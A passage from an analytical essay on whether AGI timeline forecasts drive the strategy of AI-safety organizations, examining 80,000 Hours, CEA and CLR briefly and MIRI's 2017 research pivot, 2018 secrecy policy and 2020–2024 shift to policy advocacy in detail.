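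These numbers are too uncertain to settle a decision. MacAskill and Taylor write that they could easily have ranked the short scenario highest if they had made their estimates on a different day. Their more useful conclusion is that which timelines to focus on depends on who is deciding. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively focus on even longer timelines.

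In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney sorts kinds of work by the timelines on which they can be useful. Policy work inside AI companies can be useful on very short timelines, and work on US government policy can be useful on almost any timeline. Policy work in China and in middle powers, building a career, and growing the AI safety community all need more time. Short timelines are therefore a weak reason for a careers organization like 80,000 Hours to do more of its usual work, though moving experienced people into AI jobs is quicker than training students.

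Delaney also lists one argument for optimists to focus on short timelines and one for pessimists to focus on long ones. People who think AI will probably go well expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, so they should work on that scenario. People who think disaster is very likely may see their best hope in scenarios where AI takes longer, and work on those.

On balance, Delaney suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster sees a 30% chance of arrival. This is partly because extending a plan made for short timelines is easier than speeding up one made for long timelines. The rule can justify a change of strategy even when the median hasn't moved. The invented forecaster kept her median at 20 years after an impressive new model came out, but her 30th percentile would have fallen from 12 years to just under 7, assuming probability is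 spread evenly within each period.

### Should plans depend on timelines at all?

The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, thinks most of this discussion is a distraction. In her view, the risk has been too high and too close for years, and a plan that changes with each new forecast is probably too fragile. She recommends strategies that make sense on many timelines, such as a pause.

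She also complains that people give up promising projects because these might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. She thinks they treat the median forecast as a deadline after which nothing counts, and forget what a project achieves along the way. This is one activist's impression, but if she is right, a forecast can cause people to change strategy even when it doesn't justify the change.

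Alder's table contains the same mistake. It gives the doctorates a score of zero if AGI comes early, but students could publish, advise officials or organize other students before they graduate. If that work were worth 3 points, the ordinary doctorates would score 5.8 under the new forecast, and Alder should keep them.

A writer at 80,000 Hours replied that nobody should revise their plans from month to month, but that timelines shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans. The writer also thought many people should still build careers that peak in the 2030s, since some could have about ten times as much influence by then. The head of PauseAI US agreed that career planning is one of the better uses of timelines, and said she mainly objected to using them to choose interventions.

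That concession applies to many decisions. Someone deciding whether to start a PhD must commit several years to one path, and an organization that trains or advises people makes the same choice on their behalf. Even a campaign for a pause depends partly on timelines. Delaney suspects that some international agreements need many steps in sequence, which would take time.

An essay from Multiplier offers a possible answer to her complaint that people rarely define timelines by what they can do about AI. It proposes that the default timeline should run until the most important decisions get made. An organization using this definition could shorten its timeline without expecting AGI any sooner, for example because a government was about to settle its AI policy.

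### The same forecast, opposite moves

Organizations have used shorter timelines to argue both for and against technical alignment research. MIRI mentioned them when it started new research in 2017, and worried about running out of time when it later turned from research to policy. OpenAI started a four-year research effort in response to the possibility of superintelligence within the decade.

Writers who give advice on timelines differ in the same way. One reader of Ord's essay argued that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely alignment research is to succeed, so more people should try to lengthen timelines instead. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a January 2025 post that urged people in AI safety to rethink their work, recommends heavily discounting plans that take several years and suggests both public communications and jobs in leading AI labs. Short timelines are one of seven recent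 developments it lists, along with the second Trump presidency and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model, so someone who took its advice would have had other reasons to change course besides short timelines.

The forecast doesn't determine which way strategy should change, because it gives only *T*, the years until dangerous AI, and not *R*, the years that alignment research still needs. If *T* falls from 20 to 12 and a setback raises *R* from 10 to 15, the research will finish three years too late, although either change alone would have left enough time.

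An organization in that position can try to reduce *R* by hiring researchers and narrowing the problem, or to increase *T* by campaigning for a slowdown, depending on which it thinks is feasible. If it acts only because the research has become late, the forecast influenced the pivot, since with *T* still at 20 it would have carried on as before. The setback in the research influenced the pivot just as much, and neither can be called the real reason because neither was enough alone. Which belief changed last may still explain why the pivot came when it did.

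Beliefs about feasibility seem to have mattered to two teams that study how neural networks work internally. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer these networks toward problems it can test on today's models. The team's written explanation, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, emphasizes the critical path to AGI going well and the team's comparative advantage, and says the new approach has already shown more promise.

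The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has recommitted to ambitious work. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director describes a plan to focus for six months on finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, and to spend only some time advising governments and AI companies. One of ARC's researchers wrote on its blog that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen there since 2022. Both teams moved toward the work they thought was succeeding.

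### Organizations that kept their plans or gave other reasons

Eight days after 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, another organization in the effective altruism movement, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), published a strategy that rejected such a change. CEA runs the movement's conferences, online forum and support for local groups. In *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) committed CEA to the movement's general principles "rather than becoming an AI org" and made steady growth a central goal. They wanted to rebuild momentum after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of the movement.

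The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept to this plan. Its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that staff grew from 42 to 66 during 2025 and that participation in its programs rose by 20–25%. CEA then set a lower growth target of 10–15% for 2026 to prepare for much faster growth from 2027 onward. Spending 2026 on this preparation is reasonable under broad timelines like Ord's, but would be strange for anyone sure that AGI will arrive in 2027.

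CEA's leaders had access to the same public forecasts as 80,000 Hours and agreed that reducing the risks from AI was critically important. The forecasts were therefore not enough to make a closely related organization switch its focus to AGI, though they may have been necessary for the switch at 80,000 Hours. The comparison is imperfect because the CEA strategy gives no date for AGI, and CEA's leaders may have expected it later than 80,000 Hours did. CEA also had less to gain from switching, since its strength is in running a broad community. One reader of the strategy saw the rush into AI safety as an argument for CEA's plan, because a movement that loses people to AI work has to recruit faster.

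The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, changed a good deal in 2025, but it gave reasons other than shorter timelines. When its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January, he explained that he had come to doubt whether anyone could tell if work like CLR's reduces expected suffering or increases it. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (Clifton, Cook and Taylor, 2025) reports that the conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, while the other staff and the board had not. Shorter timelines give little guidance to someone with Clifton's doubts, because they make action more urgent without showing which action would help.

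Clifton's successors did mention advances in AI capabilities as a consideration in refining the strategy. In December, however, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* attributed the year's disruption to the change of leadership and staff departures, which had forced CLR to cut back its community building. It did not give timelines as a reason, even though CLR was asking donors for $400,000 and an urgent forecast might have helped raise it. Clifton's explanation is also easy to believe, since it cast doubt on the value of the organization he was leaving. One case can't show how often organizations are this frank, but it is some reason not to assume they cite timelines whenever they need to explain a change.

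## MIRI in 2017: did the belief change before the plan did?

In April 2017, MIRI told its supporters that its senior staff now thought shorter AGI timelines more likely than they had at the previous strategy update, in August 2016. They gave several reasons. AI research was attracting more money and excitement, so it would probably attract more talent too. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab had made AGI their stated goal, and groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had gone in a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best.

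AlphaGo impressed MIRI because it needed so few new ideas. Fairly general techniques and a lot of computing power had been enough for a game that depends heavily on pattern recognition. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other fields.

All of this evidence consists of events in AI. MIRI cited no published forecasts and disclosed little about its own forecast. Its staff assigned a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035, but MIRI didn't say what the earlier probability was, so the change could have been from 20% to 30% or from 35% to 45%.

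The nearest thing to an earlier figure is a March 2016 remark by Yudkowsky, quoted in a 2019 online thread started by Riceissa. Yudkowsky said that nobody could name a year, but that judging by his own actions, he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. He chose the lower limit partly because he thought he could do very little in less than eight years. Because he inferred this forecast from his plans, it is poor evidence of what caused them. But he also wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. The bet is better evidence that he was surprised, because he made it before he knew the result.

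### Speed and direction

MIRI drew two conclusions from the new forecast. First, if AGI came soon, fewer important new players would have time to appear, so the existing leading AI groups would probably have more influence, and MIRI's relations with them would matter more. Second, some lines of research would now take too long to be useful, and AGI was more likely to resemble the machine-learning systems of the time.

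MIRI added that it had already been moving in both directions "for various reasons", and that the forecast was making it move "more quickly and confidently". By this account, MIRI would have made roughly the same changes without the forecast, but later and with more hesitation. That counts as causal influence, though more on the speed of the pivot than on its direction. As an example, MIRI said that Nate Soares, its executive director, had handed over staff management and much of the public communication to colleagues so that he could do more research.

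The admission makes the account more believable. Someone who wanted to use timelines to justify a decision already made would have had little reason to volunteer that it was partly made before the timelines changed.

MIRI's August 2016 update, which describes its plans before the announced change, confirms that it had already started moving toward machine learning and closer ties with other researchers. MIRI (2016) ranked technical progress as its first priority, a larger team second and stronger ties to other researchers third. It committed about half of its research to a new agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", based on the assumption that highly capable AI would resemble existing machine-learning systems. The other half stayed with "agent foundations", MIRI's mathematical work on how an idealized reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions.

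The two updates differ more on outreach. In August 2016, MIRI planned to hold more workshops "aimed at diverse academic audiences". Eight months later, it had cut its events budget, was holding more internal retreats, and was aiming its outreach mainly at top AI groups, other safety groups and funders. It was also collaborating on a project with DeepMind.

MIRI says in a footnote to the April update that it began spending less time on the wider AI community and more on people it knew at the labs partly because of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere. But MIRI had already seen that agenda by August 2016, when it listed it among the year's good news and still planned the broad workshops, so the agenda's publication alone doesn't explain the change. The new forecast came between then and April, and it gives a specific reason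 to concentrate on existing labs. This is the best evidence in MIRI's publications that the forecast changed what MIRI did as well as how fast. It isn't conclusive, because the agenda may have taken months to have its effect, AI labs that openly aim at AGI are worth knowing on any timeline, and the rise of those labs could have changed both the forecast and the outreach.

### The research that MIRI chose

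MIRI's machine-learning agenda shrank, though it should have grown if the forecast had shaped the content of MIRI's research. Jessica Taylor, who led the agenda, and Patrick LaVictoire, who worked on it, left in 2017. In its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI wrote that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" to reflect these two departures and the arrival of four new researchers. Three months earlier, it had attributed a change in research priorities to shorter timelines.

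In its review of the year, MIRI (2018) confirmed that it had reduced its work on the agenda, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other research. This judgement is about *R*, the time the research needs, rather than when AGI will arrive.

Meanwhile, MIRI began a research program that involved much more coding. Soares (2018) described some of its themes in November 2018, without technical details. The researchers were looking for entirely new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. They wanted the new methods to be transparent and easier to align from the start. They wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell and built software to test their intuitions.

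The possibility that AGI will come soon and resemble existing machine learning is an odd reason to choose this program, because new foundations take years to develop and someone must then adopt them. MIRI's defense was that the alternative wouldn't work at all. Soares thought that even great progress in making existing systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. Anyone who believes that may prefer an approach with some chance of success, even if it is slow. In that case, the choice of program depended on what the researchers thought could succeed, and the forecast explains only their urgency.

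The ideas behind the new program also predated the new forecast. According to Soares, Benya Fallenstein began the program's predecessor about three years before November 2018, and at least one of the new directions drew heavily on approaches Soares had considered in 2015. Those ideas existed before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. The forecast may have persuaded MIRI to put more people on them in 2017, but it can't have been their source.

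### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In its April 2017 update, MIRI also announced that it would keep the new exploratory research private at least until late 2017. It wanted to lower the risk of slightly speeding up AGI, which would leave less time for alignment research, and to let researchers think about new results without first having to weigh the safety of each one. MIRI added in a footnote that writing papers takes time.

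MIRI did publish less in 2017. In March, Soares predicted how much public progress it would make that year in each research area, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He predicted a 2 for logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, which had scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. It also scored a 2 in the review of the year. He predicted a lower score partly because he expected further progress to be hard, and partly because researchers would spend few hours on it.

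In November 2018, MIRI made most of its research private by default. It would release results only if someone explicitly decided to, usually because publication offered a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent research organization to stop openly publishing all its findings because of worries about human-level AI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had written in its own charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

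Soares gave several reasons for the policy, and they relate to timelines in different ways. One was that MIRI was in a hurry. He wrote that the staff were quite uncertain about the deadline, but many were "somewhat alarmed" by the speed of recent progress in machine learning. They expected to work faster if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders, who in his experience got little from them.

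MIRI's experience with retreats gave it another reason for privacy. When everyone at a retreat agreed that nothing would leave the room, researchers reported thinking more freely. Soares believed that they had been avoiding whole areas of thought in case an insight there turned out to be dangerous. This reason would apply whether AGI was ten years away or fifty.

The danger was that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares said publishing would be safe if MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with upper and lower bounds that makes computations more reliable but no faster. But publishing might speed up AGI if the ideas were like probability theory, which doesn't classify pictures by itself but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning.

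Shorter timelines weaken this last reason. Soares explained that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would hardly have time to influence how anyone built it. He kept the policy anyway because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want to commit to an approach that was safe only if timelines were short. An important part of the case for secrecy therefore depended on the possibility that timelines were long, so the policy wasn't a straightforward result of short timelines.

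Soares also explained why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years before. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit, get feedback and convince donors, and MIRI had been unwilling to accept those drawbacks. By 2018, outreach seemed less like a particular strength of MIRI's, and money had become less of a constraint, so the approach "now seems workable". He didn't mention a change in timelines here. This is fairly strong evidence that funding affected the timing of the policy, which MIRI announced in late 2018.

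Money is a much weaker explanation for the first private research. MIRI began to withhold more of its results in early 2017, shortly after a fundraiser that brought in $589,248 of its $750,000 goal. Its total income for 2016 was healthy, but it had not yet received the large donations that later made secrecy affordable.

### What the money changed

MIRI had wanted a second line of research long before it revised its forecast. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) described what MIRI would do at five funding levels. It could add one to three researchers to a small team if it raised $250,000. It would start building a second research team, to approach alignment from another angle, only if it raised $6 million. The fundraiser brought in $631,957.

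In December 2017, MIRI (2017) reminded donors that it had long wanted to run several research programs once it could support a larger team. It said it was now going ahead because its view of the strategic landscape had recently changed, and referred readers to the April update and to an essay by Yudkowsky on why AGI might arrive without a clear warning. MIRI therefore attributed the timing to its new views, but the condition it had set in 2015 was about money, and by December 2017 it had much more money.

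On 30 May 2017, about a month after the strategy update, an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum unexpectedly gave MIRI $1.01 million, the largest single gift it had ever received (MIRI, *Updates to the research team, and a major donation*, 2017). The gift came too late to have caused the plan MIRI had already published, but it could well have caused the much faster growth MIRI announced in December.

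The budgets support this division. The table combines figures that MIRI published between 2017 and 2019.

| Year | Planned spending | Actual spending | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | $1.65M | $1.58M |
| 2016 | $1.83M | $1.73M | $2.29M |
| 2017 | $2.0–2.2M (2016 plan); $2.1–2.5M (April 2017 plan) | just under $2.1M | $5.85M |
| 2018 | $2.8M | about $3.5M | about $4.3M by 25 November |
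| 2019 | $3.5M | about $6M | – |

MIRI's planned spending for 2017 rose only slightly between its 2016 fundraiser and its April update, and it ended up spending about what it had planned in 2016. The largest gap between the April budget and actual spending came from the departure of the machine-learning researchers. The 2017 accounts alone show no sign that MIRI had changed its mind about when AGI would arrive.

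In 2018, spending rose by about two thirds. MIRI (2018) attributed much of this to the unexpected donations, which it had used to broaden its recruiting, and noted that spending had reached the level it had projected for 2019 a year early. Both the AI forecast and the donations thus led MIRI to do sooner what it already wanted to do. The donations better explain the team's growth, because spending jumped after they came in and MIRI described what the extra money had paid for.

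The available evidence is against the idea that donors gave more because they had come to expect AGI sooner, which would have kept timelines as the main explanation. Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of MIRI's 2017 contributions, in a year when cryptocurrency prices boomed. The other big increase came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong doubts about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains the new grant of $3.75 million over three years by citing an outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. It didn't give shorter timelines as a reason. The smaller donors' motives are unknown, and some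 may have been influenced by the April update.

MIRI's hiring plans changed along with its budget. It had planned to grow slowly to 13–17 research staff and stay there. In December 2017, it set a goal of adding about ten researchers over two years, most of them software engineers, and expected to exceed its old limit. Engineers were easier to find than the unusual mathematicians MIRI had needed before, and the new research included work for them. In its summer update, MIRI (2018) reported workshops for potential recruits with strong engineering backgrounds, a ten-week internship program and two new full-time research staff.

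By November 2018, the research team had grown by two. A year later, MIRI (2019) put the total growth at eight, with a ninth person due to start in February 2020, which would bring the team to 20. MIRI had come close to its target, which shows that it was serious about its new plan but not why it adopted it. Soares attributed the hiring to research that could use more people, better finances and a need for haste, but he didn't say how much each had mattered.

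### The missing dates

MIRI's publications give good evidence on two of the five questions, showing that much else happened around the time of the pivot and that MIRI did move money and staff. But they don't show whether the decision-makers revised their forecast before they settled on the plan, which is the hoop test.

MIRI's staff date their reassessment to between August 2016 and April 2017. Soares recorded his research predictions on 21 March 2017, and by then he must have had some idea of how researchers would divide their time. Everything MIRI published is consistent with the forecast changing in October 2016 and the plan in February 2017, or with the plan changing first.

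It would also matter whose forecast changed. The April update reports an average across research staff who disagreed with one another, but Soares set the strategy and was responsible for the ideas in the update. A note giving his own probability of AGI by 2035, dated before he chose the new research, would be better evidence than the staff average, but MIRI hasn't published one. In the 2019 thread, Riceissa asked whether MIRI's leaders privately expected AGI much sooner than their public statements suggested, and the replies mostly repeated those statements or offered secondhand impressions. People also began to suspect in this period that secrecy protected short timelines from criticism.

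The reversal test doesn't apply to 2017–2018, because MIRI didn't report that its timelines had become longer again. It promised to reconsider the exploratory research in the autumn of 2017 and said its decision would depend on how the projects were progressing. It later gave up on them for reasons related to their progress.

MIRI had something to gain from a sense of urgency, since it referred to its new views in a fundraiser that collected more than $2.5 million, twice its highest target. But it didn't emphasize urgency very much. On the same page, it told long-standing supporters that, with its reserves so much stronger, this might be a better year than usual to give to somebody else.

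## MIRI's turn to policy, 2020 to 2024: separating several causes

The research program that MIRI started in 2017 was its leaders' main project until they gave up on it in 2020. They did not settle on policy and public communication until 2023. This gap makes the pivot easier to analyze than the one in 2017, because whatever made them abandon their research did not immediately make them choose policy.

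### From failed research to a public campaign

In December 2019, MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress", though the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began different experiments.

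MIRI also listed possible next steps, all of them research. It could house a wider range of approaches to alignment, commit to one entirely new approach, or carry ideas from the failed program into later work. MIRI didn't present this list as complete.

Over the next two years, MIRI looked for better plans, continued some research on a smaller scale and debated with other researchers. Its annual spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022 (MIRI, 2025). In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

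On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity would not solve alignment, so people should try to improve its slim chance of survival and count each improvement as a more dignified death. The date left some readers unsure how literally to take him. The post came out almost eight months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused the loss of hope he expressed.

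By the end of 2022, MIRI had joined public calls to stop building toward AGI. A staff member, commenting on MIRI's (2023) announcement of its new leadership team, recalled that at first it did so mostly on principle, for lack of better ideas. In February 2023, Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. MIRI wrote in its January 2024 update that the reception of both was a pleasant surprise.

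MIRI announced in October 2023 that research was no longer its top priority and that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had become chief executive. In a January 2024 update, Bourgon listed three objectives in this order: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, communication in support of that goal, and research.

In May 2024, Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained how MIRI would pursue the halt. It would speak bluntly to policymakers, their advisers and the general public instead of building coalitions around compromises, and it would leave protests to others. If governments weren't ready to stop AI development, she wanted them and the labs to prepare an "off-switch" so that they could stop it later.

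MIRI moved staff and money to fit its new strategy. According to MIRI, its communications team had two people at the start of 2024, one of whom had largely done the work alone since 2014. By December 2025 the team had about seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky. For 2026, MIRI projected spending $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which now included most of its governance work. It still did a small amount of alignment research.

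### Why the research ended

MIRI's documents suggest four possible causes, which were not all present, or new, at the same time.

| Possible cause | When MIRI gave up on its main research (2020) | When MIRI chose policy (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that timelines were short | Present, but not new | Present, but not new |
| A forecast that had recently become shorter | Not mentioned | New, for some staff |
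| The failure of the 2017 research | New | Known for more than two years |
| A receptive public and receptive officials | Not mentioned | New |

Soares did mention timelines in December 2020, writing that the work was moving too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be" and how hard alignment looked. He thought that if a project was too slow to succeed before AGI arrived, it was better to drop it and try something with a real chance. He did not write that he expected AGI sooner than before. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that impressed many researchers, about six months earlier. It may have worried him, but he didn't mention it in the statement.

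Poor results could have made the research too late by raising *R*, the number of years it still needed, even if AGI's expected arrival date had not changed. This explanation fits the statement better than AGI suddenly seeming closer.

The same failure would have had different consequences if MIRI's leaders had expected dangerous AI much later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the failure had convinced them the research needed another 25 years. That would be too late if they expected dangerous AI in 17 years, but if they expected it in 57, they would have had plenty of time and could have treated the failure as a reason to try again.

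MIRI's leaders thought AGI might come fairly soon both when they were hiring engineers for the program and when they abandoned it, so this belief alone can't explain the change. It could still have been a necessary condition. They stopped in 2020 because the research had failed, and their sense of a deadline explains why the failure led them to stop. Without the forecast they might well have carried on, so it influenced the decision even though there is no sign that it had changed.

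The pandemic may have affected the timing. In March 2020, many of MIRI's researchers moved to more rural areas, where they lived and worked together in groups. MIRI credited this arrangement with faster feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 research. The leaders might have continued that research for another year if they had stayed in their Berkeley office.

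A shortage of money is unlikely to explain MIRI's turn to policy, because MIRI could have afforded to continue its research. In 2020, it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, and about $1.1 million from other donors. Large cryptocurrency donations followed in 2021, and by October 2023 MIRI had about $20 million in reserve.

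MIRI's later treatment of its mathematical research also suggests that a shortage of time wasn't the only problem. During 2021 and 2022, MIRI didn't try to expand its Agent Foundations team, which stayed the same size. MIRI and the team separated in 2024. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

A reader of the June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) asked why MIRI had stopped sponsoring research that needed more time when it was campaigning for a halt to AI development, since the benefit of a halt is that people can use the extra time. A staff member replied that the leaders collectively didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations "in particular", although MIRI still funded other alignment work and would probably fund more.

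The staff member's answer suggests that MIRI's leaders doubted this research would succeed even with more time. If they had given it up only because AGI was too close, a plan to delay AGI should have made the research more attractive. The team's fit with MIRI may also have mattered. Other readers thought the team would be better off somewhere that believed in its work, and where it could raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

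By January 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky had a more radical doubt, believing that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people. Someone with this view would have little reason to do alignment research even if AGI were 50 years away. But it would be a mistake to assume they already held this view in 2020, when Soares still had some hope in the theory behind the failed program.

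### Why MIRI chose policy

By the end of 2020, MIRI's program had failed and its leaders sensed that time was short, but they did not turn to policy then. They spent two years searching for another approach, a period in which Soares recalled low morale and few hopeful paths. This suggests that the failed program and the sense of urgency were not enough on their own to make them choose policy.

That is what we would expect if the failure had made research look worse without making policy look any better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leaders had once given research a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe and policy a 1% chance. After the failure, their estimate for research also fell to 1%, so neither plan looked better than the other. If the events of 2023 then raised their estimate for policy to 3%, policy became the better plan, though it was still likely to fail. Bourgon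 similarly thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

The January 2024 update gives two reasons for the change of mind. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and it had more hope of influencing the public and governments because of the "moderate success" of its communications. Bourgon wrote that, until recently, the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so large that MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress.

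Several events in 2023 changed that view. One was the response to Yudkowsky's interview and article. Another was a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, signed by the chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and by hundreds of scientists and other public figures. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

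Part of this change may have been MIRI learning that the public was more receptive than it had assumed. A staff member said in October 2023 that MIRI had grown used to its arguments failing to persuade people in the technology industry and had given too much weight to that experience. On this account, ordinary people might have listened earlier if MIRI had tried to reach them. But the staff member also thought it mattered that people could now use GPT-4 and see for themselves what it could do.

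MIRI had also been reticent because its staff had long generally believed that talking about how powerful AI could become would excite people and speed up its development. By 2023, many of them thought AI had attracted so much energy and attention that silence no longer helped. This reason for speaking out would apply whether AGI was five or twenty-five years away, as long as the race to build it had begun.

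Shorter timelines may also have contributed to MIRI's turn to policy. Bourgon put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first on his list of developments that had moved MIRI toward outreach. The models had impressed some of the staff more than expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI had drawn a similar lesson from AlphaGo in 2017, when it lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI still needed. But Bourgon limited the claim to "some of us", and said these people "already had short timelines".

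The new models alarmed some of MIRI's staff and also made the public readier to listen. If the models had alarmed the staff but journalists and senators had ignored them, MIRI would have been more desperate, with no better plan than in 2022. If the public had reacted as it did but nobody at MIRI had changed their forecast, MIRI would probably have made much the same pivot, perhaps with a little less urgency. The research would still have failed, time would still have seemed short, and policy would still have looked more promising than before.

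The public's response can't explain MIRI's first steps, however. MIRI was already calling for a stop in late 2022, and it began trying out Bourgon as its leader in February 2023, before the *TIME* article. The staff member who recalled the 2022 calls said the greater optimism about policy came mostly in 2023. So the public's response seems to have turned something MIRI was doing for lack of a better idea into its main strategy.

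MIRI's standing belief that time was short was probably as necessary for this decision as for the earlier one. In reply to readers of the January update, a staff member wrote that without the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time", they would be much less keen on government intervention. People inside an organization rarely state the counterfactual so directly. But the premise combines the arrival date of AGI with the difficulty of alignment, so the reply doesn't show how much depended on the date.

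The policy plan would also make less sense if timelines were extremely short, because the major powers would probably take years to negotiate an agreement. The plan suits someone who expects AGI in about nine years better than someone who expects it in two.

### What had happened to the forecast

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were under ten years, but one was 52. MIRI didn't report how many people took part, so we can't tell how much that one answer raised the mean. The other answers averaged 10.4 years if ten people took part, or 12.6 if twenty did, in which case some of the others must also have given fairly long timelines.

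The 2017 forecast is less precise. MIRI's research staff gave a medium-to-high probability that there would be no AGI by 2035. If "medium" meant about 50%, their median was around 2035 or later, and the median in the 2023 poll was at least three years earlier. Bourgon's statement that AGI "no longer seems likely" to be 30 or more years away also suggests a change, though he didn't say when it happened.

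This comparison is weak evidence. The team had changed a lot in six years, and the two forecasts may not have used the same definition of AGI. The passage of time alone would also have moved a prediction of 2035 from 18 years away to 12. And the poll took place at about the time MIRI announced its new priorities, so it can't show what the respondents had believed before MIRI settled on them.

Soares's retirement saving is some evidence that he held his beliefs well before either decision. He has not paid into his retirement account for a decade because he expects AI to kill everyone, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. That would mean he stopped in about 2016. Giving up savings is stronger evidence than a remembered opinion, but it doesn't require a very short timeline, because a worker who expects to retire in the 2050s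 has no use for the account if the catastrophe comes in 2045.

MIRI's published wording became a little more urgent after the pivot. In a September 2024 briefing, MIRI (2024) would not rule out superintelligence within a year or two and would be surprised if it were still several decades away. The following year, in *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) again would not rule out a year or two, but they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. MIRI's timelines haven't lengthened since it chose policy, so the reversal test can't yet be applied.

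### A dissent and some objections

MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities, and Bourgon included her comments in a footnote to the update. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy and communications in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental researchers and more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She expected persuading AI labs and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

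Thiergart presumably knew the same facts about AI progress as her colleagues, and she didn't dispute that AGI might come soon. She disagreed with them about what MIRI was good at and how quickly governments would act. People who share a forecast can still choose different programs, as Alder's two directors did. MIRI later set up a Technical Governance Team that studies questions such as how to monitor the chips used to train AI, which is close to some of what she asked for.

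Most of the substantial objections from readers were also about how hard alignment is rather than when AGI would arrive. One reader thought somebody might solve the problem, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. This reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, until Einstein dropped the idea and made rapid progress. The reader worried that MIRI was mistaking the failure of its own concepts for evidence that the problem was hopeless.

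If that is right, MIRI may have been correct about the deadline and still wrong to leave research. But although sudden breakthroughs happen, nobody can schedule one, and an organization that thinks it has about nine years may reasonably not want to depend on one.

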